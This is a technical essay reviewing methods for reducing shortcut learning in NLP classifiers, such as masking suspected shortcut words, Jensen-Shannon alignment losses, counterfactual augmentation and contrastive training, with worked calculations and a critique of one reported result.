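On MNLI, the bias-only model of Li and colleagues gets 97.25% of its test examples right after training on only 2,000. BERT-base reads both sentences in full and trains on all 392,702 pairs, but scores 84.5% on the development set. The fastText model that read only the hypothesis got about 54% right. Li and colleagues take the 97.25% as confirmation that their bias-only model measures shortcuts well. But it would be very strange if three words from a text predicted the label better than the whole text does, and the paper does not rule out several other explanations.

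The encodings of the three words may carry information about the whole sentence pair, since BERT's vector for a word depends on the words around it. If the encoder has already been fine-tuned, the vector may even show which label BERT will predict. Li and colleagues don't say whether the encoder reads the full text or only the three words, or whether it has been fine-tuned. The short training makes simpler explanations, such as learning which words tend to go with which label, harder to believe. Training on 2,000 examples in batches of 18 gives about 110 weight updates. That could be enough to learn to copy out an answer already present in the encodings, but it seems very few for learning which labels go with thousands of different words.

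Copying BERT's answers would normally give about 84.5% accuracy, which is what BERT scores on new text. But the 10,000 test examples came from the MNLI training set, and the model that supplied the attribution scores had already trained on that whole set 12 times. A model trained that long is usually far more accurate on its training examples than on new ones. If the encodings came from that model, they could reveal the correct label for much more than 84.5% of the examples. A fairer comparison would be BERT's accuracy on the same 10,000 examples, which Li and colleagues don't report.

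The choice of words may also reveal the label, because Li and colleagues compute the attribution scores for the correct label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this problem label leakage and prove that words selected using the true label can predict it better than the full input does. In their example, a patient's hospital notes include the phrase "pt denies chest pain" and suggest a 55% chance of readmission. If a selection made knowing that the patient was readmitted leaves out "denies", which counts against readmission, the chance appears to be 80%.

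Jethani and colleagues count Integrated Gradients among the methods that can leak, but DBR's version probably leaks less than most. Li and colleagues use the length of each attribution vector and ignore its direction, so a word that counts strongly against the correct label can score as high as one that favours it. With only two labels, using length removes the leak entirely. The two probabilities add up to one, so the attribution vectors for one label are the exact negatives of those for the other and have the same lengths. The same three words therefore score highest whichever label is correct. MNLI has three labels, so some leakage is still possible, but the encodings seem more likely to be the main cause of the 97.25%.

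Jethani and colleagues also prove that selecting words for the predicted label avoids leakage on average, as long as the selection depends only on the text. That wouldn't help much here, because a model that has memorised the training labels will usually predict them. Splitting the training set into two parts and scoring each with a model trained on the other would be better. One control that could help tell the explanations apart is to give the bias-only model three random words from each text. If it still got about 97% right, the encodings would be the cause.

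Soft masking depends on how the shortcut degrees are distributed. Suppose the bias-only model is always very confident, and in three examples it gives the most likely label probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, with the rest divided evenly among the other labels. Rescaling turns these into masking probabilities of 1, 0.50 and 0. Tiny differences in confidence would then decide which words are masked, and soft masking would be close to random masking. This may not happen in practice, because a model can be accurate without being confident, but Li and colleagues don't show the distribution.

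### What to put in the gap

The table shows four ways of hiding "not" in the hypothesis about the bamboo seller.

| Filler | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A woman is taking money for any of her sticks | Can reverse the meaning without leaving a trace |
| MASK token | A woman is ___ taking money for any of her sticks | Rare in ordinary fine-tuning, and shows where the word was |
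| Neutral placeholder | A woman is somehow taking money for any of her sticks | Has to fit the grammar |
| Plausible substitute | A woman is still taking money for any of her sticks | Can change the correct label |

Deletion is especially risky with negation. Removing a word like "not" gives the masked copy roughly the opposite meaning of the full input, so a model trained to give both the same answer has to treat a sentence and its denial as equivalent. A visible gap at least leaves the meaning open. For a name, a placeholder may work better. "Someone is a great spinner of a yarn" keeps everything in the review except that the person is Spielberg.

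Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SNLI and SST-2, ten times each with different random seeds, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test texts. The same tokens disappeared under every method, so any difference in accuracy came from the filler. Besides deletion and the MASK token, they tested:

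- replacing the word's vector with zeros
- blocking attention to the word, so that it contributes nothing to the vectors of other words
- having a language model fill the gap in many ways and combining the predictions on all the resulting texts

The MASK token and blocked attention did best. The better of the two beat the next method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the MASK token for BERT. Substitutes from a language model were often more than 10 points below the best method, which is surprising, since they produce the most natural text. But when most of the words are missing, a language model probably adds a lot of content that points to the wrong label. This should be less of a problem when only three words are missing.

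### Why masked texts are unfamiliar, and what training on them changes

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with fillers using a small example. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then replaces each word with the MASK token. The inputs are now identical, so the model gives the same answer to all of them. Fine-tuning never taught it what that answer should be, so the answer depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. The problem is less extreme in longer texts, but if a prediction changes when "not" is masked, the unfamiliar token may still be part of the reason.

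Their remedy is to train on masked texts. They double each training batch by adding a masked copy of every text, which keeps the original label and a randomly chosen 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. BERT's accuracy on masked SNLI texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The differences between the fillers almost disappeared, and the largest they mention is 2.2 points, between blocked attention and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed.

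This is compatible with the finding of Moon and colleagues that training on masked texts with their labels was worse than training the model to restore the hidden words. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on masked texts, while Moon and colleagues measured how well the model handled complete texts from other sources. A model can get better at reading masked texts without getting better at handling complete texts from other sources.

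DBR's new model trains on masked copies throughout, so they should soon become familiar inputs. The choice of filler therefore probably matters less than it would for a model that is first given masked text at test time.

### When the gap itself becomes a shortcut

A model trained on masked texts can also learn to use the MASK token as a shortcut. Suppose we mask only "no", "not" and "never", and 75% of the examples containing these words are labeled contradiction. In the masked copies, 75% of the examples containing the MASK token are then labeled contradiction too. Training the model to give the same answer on both versions doesn't prevent it from using this pattern, because it can do so by answering "contradiction" whenever the text contains either a negation word or the MASK token.

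Researchers who test attribution methods on images have studied how a mask can itself give away the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If an attribution method finds the object and the researchers black it out, a new classifier trained on these pictures can still get the answer right, because the black patch is where the object was.

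They separate the two sources of information with an equation. Here $C$ is the label, $M$ is the mask (the pattern of hidden positions), $x'$ is the masked input, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is all the information the masked input contains about the label. The first term on the right is what the remaining content reveals, and the second is what the mask reveals. The last term subtracts whatever the mask would add for someone who already has the masked input. If the filler is a reserved value that never occurs otherwise, the masked input shows exactly where the mask is, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full. Rong and colleagues found that, on real data, popular attribution methods leak a significant amount of information about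 the label through the mask.

The MASK token is a reserved value of this kind. Hard masking gives every text of reasonable length the same number of gaps, so a model can't infer anything from the number, but it might from their positions. Only a few words fit the gap in "is ___ taking money", and BERT was pretrained largely to fill such gaps, so it may well recover "not" from the grammar.

Hiding a few random words alongside the suspected ones would weaken the cue, but it would also remove more of the text. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes an evaluation method for images that trains its model with a random half of the pixels hidden. Random positions have no connection with the label, so the model can't use them as a shortcut. MASKER's probability of 0.5 doesn't have the same effect, because every gap in the copies with hidden keywords still marks a keyword.

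Rong and colleagues recommend fillers that reveal as little as possible about the mask. For text, this would mean plausible substitutes for the masked words, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. But a substitute that hides the gap can also change the sentence's meaning.

### Changing the label along with the word

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, accept that a substitute changes the meaning and change the label to match. They keep the shortcut word and replace the word that decides the label with its opposite. In their Kindle reviews, "free" occurs mostly in negative reviews. They copy the negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", replace "boring" with "interesting", and label the copy positive. "Free" now occurs once with each label, so it is less predictive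 of either.

To find the deciding words, Wang and Culotta first fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a positive or negative weight, and keep the words with large weights. For each word, they look for two nearly identical texts with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the texts match closely enough apart from that word, they treat the word as deciding the label. Human annotators agreed for 27 of the 32 words found in film reviews and 19 of the 23 in Kindle reviews. The opposites of these words come from an online dictionary and must have weights of the opposite sign.

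Adding these copies to the training data changed the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.92, so the classifier still used the shortcut, but less. Wang and Culotta then tested the classifier on reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment.

| Test data | Original training data | With generated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, edited | 61.5% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews, unedited | 81.6% | 74.2% |
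| Kindle reviews, edited | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| Kindle reviews, unedited | 88.8% | 86.6% |

The classifier gained a lot on edited film reviews but lost 7.4 points on ordinary ones. Reversing the wrong word also teaches the model something false, whereas masking the wrong word only removes information. For example, if the procedure replaced "free" with "expensive" and reversed the label, the copy would describe an expensive, boring book but be labelled as a positive review.

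The approach is hard to apply to natural language inference. Because there are three labels, changing a word doesn't determine the new label. Negating an entailed hypothesis produces a contradiction, but negating a neutral hypothesis usually leaves it neutral. Many of the words that decide the label, such as names and numbers, also have no opposite.

### Masking in training, at test time or both

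Wang and colleagues tried hiding their confirmed shortcut words in the training data, in the test data and in both. Each option has a different weakness.

Masking at test time needs no new training, so it can be applied to a model already in use. But that model probably wasn't fine-tuned on masked texts, and its answers to them are less predictable. The words to mask also have to be chosen from a fixed list or based on the model's own prediction. DBR's selection method wouldn't work unchanged, because it computes attribution scores for the correct label, which is unknown at test time.

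Masking a listed word in the training data keeps the model from learning the link between that word and a label. But the word is visible at test time, and the model may treat it much like similar words that weren't on the list. If "Spielberg" is masked but the names of other successful directors are not, what the model learns about those names could transfer to his.

Masking words in both the training and test texts makes the two alike, but the model can then never use the hidden words. If the list of words to mask contains "always" and "never", "The shop is always open" and "The shop is never open" both become "The shop is ___ open". When the correct labels differ, the model has to get one wrong. DBR masks only during training and gives the new model the full input alongside the masked copy, so it can still learn what the hidden words mean.

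## Training the model to answer alike with and without the words

The simplest way to use a masked copy is to give it the original label and add it to the training data. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, did this with identity terms, which are words that name a social group. They added copies that blanked out these terms and copies that swapped one term for another, which improved a fairness score on two classification tasks.

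Labelled masked copies train the model to predict the label without the hidden words, but they don't penalise it for using those words when they are visible. For example, if a contradiction has "not" in the hypothesis, the model might give the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the full input and 0.40 on the masked copy. Training on both with the label raises both probabilities, but the model can still rely on "not" in the full input and use the context only when the word is masked. An alignment loss penalises the difference between 0.90 and 0.40, which is the effect of hiding "not".

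The label is also a poor target when the hidden word is needed to determine it. Someone who reads that the woman "is ___ taking money" can't be sure of a contradiction, but training on a masked copy with the original label teaches the model to be sure. An alignment loss only requires the same answer on both versions, at any level of confidence, although this also has a drawback when the word is needed.

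An alignment loss sometimes adds very little. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares a language model's predictions from full and masked contexts and proves that their Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of disagreement defined below, can't exceed the sum of the two cross-entropy losses. If a model learns to give the correct label a probability near one on both versions, the alignment loss has almost no disagreement left to penalise, so it matters most where the masked copy remains hard.

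### Measuring the disagreement

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, over the same labels:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, as for the cross-entropy losses above. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. If $p$ is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and $q$ is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the divergence is 0.551 in one direction and 0.751 in the other. It is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a label to which $p$ gives a positive probability.

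The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each prediction with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

It is the same in either order and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.693. Li and colleagues use it as the alignment loss in DBR. If $p$ is the prediction on the full input, $q$ the prediction on the masked copy and $y$ the correct label, the objective is

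$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p, q).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1.5 for MNLI and QQP, and 3 for FEVER. QQP is a dataset of question pairs in which the model has to recognise duplicates.

With the two predictions above, and the first label as the correct one, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The average $m$ is (0.65, 0.175, 0.175).
2. The divergence of the full-input prediction from the average is $0.90\log(0.90/0.65) + 2 \times 0.05\log(0.05/0.175)$, or 0.168.
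3. The divergence of the masked-copy prediction from the average is $0.40\log(0.40/0.65) + 2 \times 0.30\log(0.30/0.175)$, or 0.129.
4. Half the sum of the two is 0.148 nats.

The cross-entropy on the full input is $-\log 0.90$, or 0.105. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the total loss is 0.328, and about two thirds of it comes from the disagreement. The model would learn little more from this example in ordinary training, but with DBR it keeps learning from it.

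The method extends to more than two versions of a text. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes training on several wordings of the same example, treating none as the original, and averaging the Jensen-Shannon divergence over every pair. Several masked copies of one text could be compared in the same way.

### How the penalty changes each prediction

The same network processes the full input and the masked copy. Its last layer produces a logit for each label, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The gradient of the loss shows how strongly training pushes each logit up or down. These are the pushes on the correct label's logit in the example:

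| Source | Full input | Masked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | up 0.100 | none |
| Alignment loss, λ = 1.5 | down 0.107 | up 0.184 |
| Alignment loss, λ = 3 | down 0.213 | up 0.369 |

At $\lambda = 1.5$ the two pushes on the full input almost cancel, so training mainly raises the model's confidence on the masked copy. At $\lambda = 3$ the model also becomes less confident on the full input. Labelling the masked copy would give a stronger push of 0.600 on that copy, but would not limit the model's confidence on the full input.

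In DBR, the masked copy has no label loss, so the model's prediction on it is trained only to match the prediction on the full input. When the full-input prediction is wrong, which is most likely early in training, the alignment loss pulls the masked-copy prediction towards the same wrong answer.

The model can lower the penalty either by using the context better, which raises the correct label's probability on the masked input, or by becoming less certain on the full input. The next table compares the two using the probability of the correct label. The rest is split evenly between the other two labels.

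| Situation | Full input | Masked copy | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Total, λ = 1.5 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.148 | 0.328 | 0.551 |
| Better use of context | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.135 |
| Less certainty | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.261 | 0.072 | 0.370 | 0.479 |

If the context contains enough information, using it better is by far the best solution at either setting. If it doesn't, the masked prediction stays at 0.40 and the model can only adjust its prediction on the full input. The total loss is then lowest at a full-input confidence of 0.89 for $\lambda = 1.5$ and 0.77 for $\lambda = 3$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore makes the model less confident on texts where the hidden word was needed for the prediction.

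Li and colleagues found that models trained with DBR were less confident overall than ordinary ones. They interpret this as a sign that the models depend less on shortcuts. That may be right, but both ways of lowering the penalty can reduce confidence. Accuracy on the masked copies would help distinguish the two, because it should rise if the model uses the context better. However, a model that treats the MASK token as a shortcut could show the same rise.

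One variation would treat the full-input prediction as a fixed target, so that the alignment loss changes only the masked prediction. This would remove the pressure on the model to become less certain, but also the direct pressure against using the shortcut word when it is visible. That direct pressure is the main advantage of an alignment loss over labelled copies.

### Aligning probabilities or representations

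Li and colleagues write that DBR brings the representations of the two versions together, but their formula compares output probabilities. A representation is the vector from which the model's last layer computes those probabilities. In BERT-base, it is the final CLS vector, which has 768 components.

Very different CLS vectors can give the same probabilities. With three labels, the probabilities depend only on the differences between three logits, so two numbers determine them. The CLS vector can therefore change in 766 independent directions without affecting the probabilities. A DBR model could give the same probabilities for both versions while its CLS vector still records that one of them contained "not". This matters little if the classifier stays the same, but the shortcut might come back if someone reuses the encoder for another task.

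*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) aligns representations directly, through an optional penalty on the squared distance between the CLS vectors of a text and an altered version of it. A second penalty, the average squared attribution score of the words flagged as shortcuts, discourages the model from using those words and doesn't require comparing two predictions. Both penalties have a weight of 0.1. The attribution penalty was the essential one, and the best results on the hardest transfers between datasets came from leaving out the vector alignment. Aligning whole vectors may be too strict, because replacing "not" with a gap changes a sentence's meaning, and a useful vector should arguably reflect that.

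These options can also be combined. For example, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes an image classifier that learns the correct label from both the masked and the unmasked picture, while a squared-error penalty reduces the distance between the two pictures' vectors.

### Restoring the words, or declining to answer

MASKER doesn't compare the two versions at all. Moon and colleagues add two losses to the ordinary cross-entropy, one for each of their two kinds of masked copy. For a copy $\tilde{x}$ with hidden keywords, the reconstruction loss is

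$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MKR}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{hidden}} -\log p(t_i \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $t_i$ is the original word in position $i$. For a copy $\hat{x}$ that has lost most of its other words, the entropy penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between equal probabilities for all $C$ classes and the model's prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MER}} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{p(c \mid \hat{x})}.$$

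With three classes, a confident prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has a loss of 0.934, while (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) has a loss of 0.057.

The reconstruction loss makes the model learn from the context, but the model can still use any visible keyword. Some of what it learns may also be irrelevant to the task. To restore "Spielberg", it has to learn what kind of review mentions him, which has little to do with whether the review is positive.

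The entropy penalty serves the purpose more directly, and it works in the opposite way to an alignment loss. DBR removes the suspected words and trains the model to give the same answer, while the entropy penalty removes nearly everything else and trains the model to favor no answer. This is reasonable when the remaining word is "Spielberg", but less so when it is "excellent", which is good evidence of a positive review even without context. Moon and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy because no real text looks like these masked copies.

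The reconstruction loss always has a weight of 0.001. The entropy penalty has the same weight when the aim is to detect unfamiliar texts, and 0.0001 when it is accuracy on other datasets. At a weight of 0.001, even the confident prediction above adds less than 0.001 to the total loss. This may still matter late in training, because a correct answer with a probability of 0.999 has a cross-entropy of only 0.001.

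MASKER also needs more training. Moon and colleagues trained BERT for six to eight passes through the data instead of three or four, and halved the learning rate of the embedding layers to keep training stable. They also tried forcing all words to have equal attention weights, but this worsened both classification and the detection of unfamiliar texts.

### Comparing two words instead of a word and a gap

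For some shortcut words, it makes more sense to replace the word than to hide it. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. One of them gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They compared three remedies:

- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same IDENTITY token.
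- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies with a different identity term and the original label.
- Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts.

Blindness guarantees equal treatment of the terms on the list because it replaces them all with the same token. But it leaves other clues to the same group in place, so "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the replacement. It also removes distinctions that matter. "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", since only "gay" is a common insult, but a blind classifier has to give both the same score.

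Logit pairing leaves the words visible. If $g(x)$ is the logit for "toxic", $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with another identity term, and $J$ is the ordinary loss on the correct label, the objective is

$$\sum_{x} J(x) + \lambda \sum_{x} \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|.$$

Garg and colleagues draw one random $x'$ for each text at each training step. In one variant, they apply the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where replacing the identity term is less likely to change the correct label. They single out blindness and logit pairing as the methods that addressed the problem without harming the classifier's performance. This result supports penalising a difference in output directly instead of only adding labelled copies, though the models were convolutional networks, an older design than BERT.

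The logit penalty gives more weight to differences between confident predictions than DBR's divergence does. In logits, the gap between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 is 2.3, while the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is only 0.4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence reverses the order, at 0.002 for the first gap and 0.005 for the second. Much of the logit penalty therefore falls on pairs where the model already gives the same answer with high confidence, while the divergence gives more weight to pairs near the boundary between labels, where a small difference can change the answer.

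Pairing also avoids the unfamiliar MASK token, but it requires words that should be interchangeable. Identity terms often are, as are directors' names, but "not" has no interchangeable counterpart.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training teaches a model to give some examples similar internal representations and others different ones. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, use it to remove shortcuts from those representations. A small classifier given only BERT's vectors recognised MNLI examples with the negation shortcut 85.4% of the time. This rose to between 86.7% and 89.2% after three older remedies (example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation). After their own method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), it was 80.3%.

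DCT works with complete texts and hides nothing. For each training text, the loss pulls its vector towards those of certain texts, called positives, and pushes it away from others, called negatives. The choice of these texts depends on a bias-only model, in this case a small version of BERT:

1. Collect the training texts for which the bias-only model gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. Their shortcuts probably point to the wrong answer.
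2. From this collection, take as positives the 150 texts with the correct label whose vectors are least similar to the current text's.
3. As a negative, take the text with a different label that looks most similar to the bias-only model. Repeat this choice for each pass through the data, because the influence of each shortcut changes during training.
4. Add further negatives from a long queue of recently processed texts.

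For a contradiction that contains "not", a typical positive might be a contradiction without a negation word, and a typical negative might be a neutral pair with "not". A vector that mainly encoded the negation word would place the contradiction closer to the negative than to the positive. The loss divides the dot products between vectors by 0.04 and then exponentiates them, so a difference of 0.1 between two dot products becomes a factor of about 12. This loss contributes a tenth of the total objective, and cross-entropy contributes the rest.

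With randomly chosen positives and negatives, most of the improvement on HANS disappeared. DCT avoids having to find individual shortcut words, but it depends on a bias-only model whose mistakes reflect the relevant shortcuts.

*FAIRFLOW* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) uses contrastive training to keep a model undecided when its input or internal representation is damaged. For example, if the premise is "Fun for children" and the hypothesis is "Fun for adults but not children", a model given only the hypothesis shouldn't choose a label, even if the word "not" is associated with one. Other kinds of damage include shuffling the words, dropping half of them, using only the first two layers of the encoder, and setting 90% of the final vector to zero.

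Each batch contains $n$ ordinary examples, $n$ damaged versions and one artificial example whose output is fixed at equal probabilities. The loss brings together the outputs of ordinary examples with the same label. It does the same for a group made up of all the damaged versions and the artificial example. Without the artificial example, the outputs of the damaged versions could converge on any answer. The weight of this loss is 0.1.

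Each kind of damaged input goes through its own small network before the output. This network could meet the training goal by learning to produce equal probabilities for anything, with little change in the shared encoder. The reported gains on challenge sets suggest that the encoder changes more than that.

FairFlow and DBR can train a model toward contradictory outputs for the same input. In a six-word review, DBR might hide three suspected shortcut words, and FairFlow, which drops half of the words at random, might leave the same three words visible. DBR would train the model to give the same answer as for the full review, while FairFlow would train it to favor no label. The right output depends on whether the remaining words determine the label, which neither method checks. Cheng and Amiri acknowledge that part of an input is sometimes enough, but they consider it safer for the model to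 favor no label.

### A separate stage on masked inputs

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) keep the original labels but use the masked copies only after ordinary training has finished. They developed the method for images, where a model may recognise cows by the grass behind them. They black out the regions that contributed most to each of the trained classifier's predictions, then train the same model on the masked pictures for a single pass. The model then has to rely on other clues, such as the cow itself.

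Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues limit the second stage to one pass with a small learning rate, such as the last and lowest one from ordinary training. With a higher rate or more passes, the model lost useful features it had learned before, probably because the second stage contains no complete pictures. They got the best results by masking regions whose score was more than two standard deviations above the picture's average. Lower thresholds removed too much of the picture, and a higher one removed almost nothing.

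In one test, a small blue square appeared on 99% of the training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and on 1% of those of 5 to 9. MaskTune did much better than ordinary training and also beat masking a random region, so the choice of region mattered. The method is attractive for text because a team with a finished model would need only the masked copies and one more training pass. But it hides the strongest clues whether or not they are shortcuts, and its second stage does not penalise differences between the model's predictions for the original and masked inputs.

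### Running the training

A full DBR run has four stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained encoder in the ordinary way. Li and colleagues train BERT-base for 12 passes in batches of 32.
2. Use this model to find the suspected shortcut words in every training text.
3. For soft masking, train the bias-only model and set the masking probabilities.
4. Start again from the pretrained encoder. For each batch of 18 texts, draw new masked copies, run both versions through the model, and update it using the combined loss. This also takes 12 passes, at a learning rate of 0.00002.

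Only the model from the last stage is used after training, and it takes no more compute to run than ordinary BERT, but training takes much more. Stage 1 takes 12 passes through the data, and stage 4 takes the equivalent of 24 because each text appears in two versions. Integrated Gradients with 100 steps would add about 100 more, bringing the total to roughly eleven times the compute of ordinary training. With a single gradient per text, the total would be about three times. The attribution method therefore affects training compute far more than the alignment loss does. FairFlow takes less compute because it needs no separate model. Cheng and Amiri report 4.9 hours for MNLI on one GPU, compared with 4.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

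The main settings are $\lambda$, the number of words to hide and the masking probability. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one setup may not work in another. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) tests R-Drop, which runs the same text through a model twice with different random units switched off and penalises disagreement between the two outputs. With the penalty weight set to 1.0 in both cases, R-Drop raised the score by 0.6 points in one training recipe and lowered it by 0.5 in another, on different test data. R-Drop would be a useful control for DBR, to show how much of any gain comes from penalising disagreement in general.

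To judge $\lambda$ from the loss curves, it helps to plot the cross-entropy and the divergence separately. Li and colleagues observed that the loss fell more slowly with DBR than in ordinary training during the first pass, and took this as a sign that the model was relying less on shortcuts. But a total that includes an extra penalty could fall more slowly anyway. The divergence should start near zero, because an untrained classifier gives almost the same answer to everything, and then rise as the model picks up its first shortcuts. After that, the objective suggests the following patterns:

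| Cross-entropy on the full input | Divergence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as fast as in ordinary training | Stays high or keeps rising | λ is too low |
| Falls more slowly, but ends close to the ordinary level | Falls steadily | λ is reasonable |
| Levels off far above the ordinary level | Close to zero | λ is too high |

In the extreme case, the model gives the same uninformative answer to every text, with or without the hidden words. With three equally common labels, the cross-entropy then stays near 1.10 and the divergence near zero.

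The curves can rule out bad values of $\lambda$ but can't identify the best one. In-distribution accuracy is also a poor guide, because the shortcut still works on that data, so a small $\lambda$ will tend to look best. Tuning on a challenge set avoids this problem, but the final test then needs a different challenge set, or the result will look better than it is.

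## When the hidden word carries the meaning

An alignment loss trains a model to give similar answers with and without the hidden words, which makes sense only if those words don't affect the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives one example where this is true and one where it isn't.

The review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive when the name is hidden. "Spielberg" is an irrelevant word here, meaning that it can change without changing the correct label. "Not" is a needed word in the inference pair with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which is labeled contradiction. With "not" hidden, the hypothesis becomes "The differential will ___ grow", and even a careful reader can't label the pair, because the missing word might be "not"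 or "also".

The word "not" is also a shortcut word. It is correlated with the contradiction label partly because crowd workers negated sentences out of habit and partly because negation changes what a sentence claims. A training method should remove only the influence of the habit, but masking "not" also removes its meaning from the sentence.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $x_i$ be a word in a text, $x_{-i}$ the rest of the text, and $Y(X_i = x_i)$ the label that would be correct if position $i$ held that word.

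The probability of necessity starts from a text that contains the word and has label $y$. It is the chance that the correct label changes when another word that fits the context takes its place:

$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y = y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency starts from a text that lacks the word and has some other label. It is the chance that putting the word in produces label $y$:

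$$\text{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i} = x_{-i},\; Y \neq y\big).$$

Averaging over many texts gives the word one probability of necessity and one probability of sufficiency. An irrelevant word is low on both. A needed word has a high probability of necessity. If it is also a shortcut word, its probability of sufficiency is low because it determines the label only together with other words.

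To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had RoBERTa-large replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples per feature, then labelled the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a punctuation cue. These estimates are rough because the samples were small, and the true value for negation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

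The averages also hide large differences in how much a word matters from one text to another. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking "This will not work!", the word "angrily" creates the contradiction and "not" hardly matters. A film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" the reviewer's meaning depends on it. "Excellent" probably varies in the same way, since it may be the only praise in a short review, while a long enthusiastic one would still be positive without it.

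Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any word. For masking, the probability of necessity is more useful because it estimates how often the original label will no longer fit the masked copy.

Whether a word is irrelevant also depends on the task. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't affect that prediction, but in a sentiment task the same change reverses the label. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a property $Z$ if

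$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z',$$

where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been had the property taken the value $z$. An alignment loss trains for something close to this, with "word visible" and "word hidden" as the two values.

Veitch and colleagues study how to approach invariance without such pairs of texts. The right penalty then depends on how the data arose. If a star rating shaped the review, predictions should be independent of $Z$ among reviews with the same rating. If the text shaped the label and a hidden common cause links the label to $Z$, predictions should be independent of $Z$ overall. The wrong penalty can fail to produce invariance or discard useful information. Masking avoids this choice by constructing the pair directly, but someone still has to judge that $Z$ shouldn't matter.

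### Removing each kind of feature from a model

Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses access to a feature. They compared word overlap with an artificial cue they planted in MNLI, a "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. The cue appeared in 25% of the examples, and 90% of those were neutral.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a subsample of the data in which the feature no longer predicted the label. Any later loss of accuracy therefore couldn't come simply from losing a shortcut. Then they applied iterative null-space projection, which works as follows:

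1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the feature from the model's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the direction that the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat.

After about 300 rounds, the probes had become much worse at detecting word overlap. At the same point, MNLI accuracy dropped sharply on pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the worst-affected group. Removing "!!" did not significantly affect accuracy. Removing negation had an intermediate effect, with accuracy holding steady for longer before dropping suddenly.

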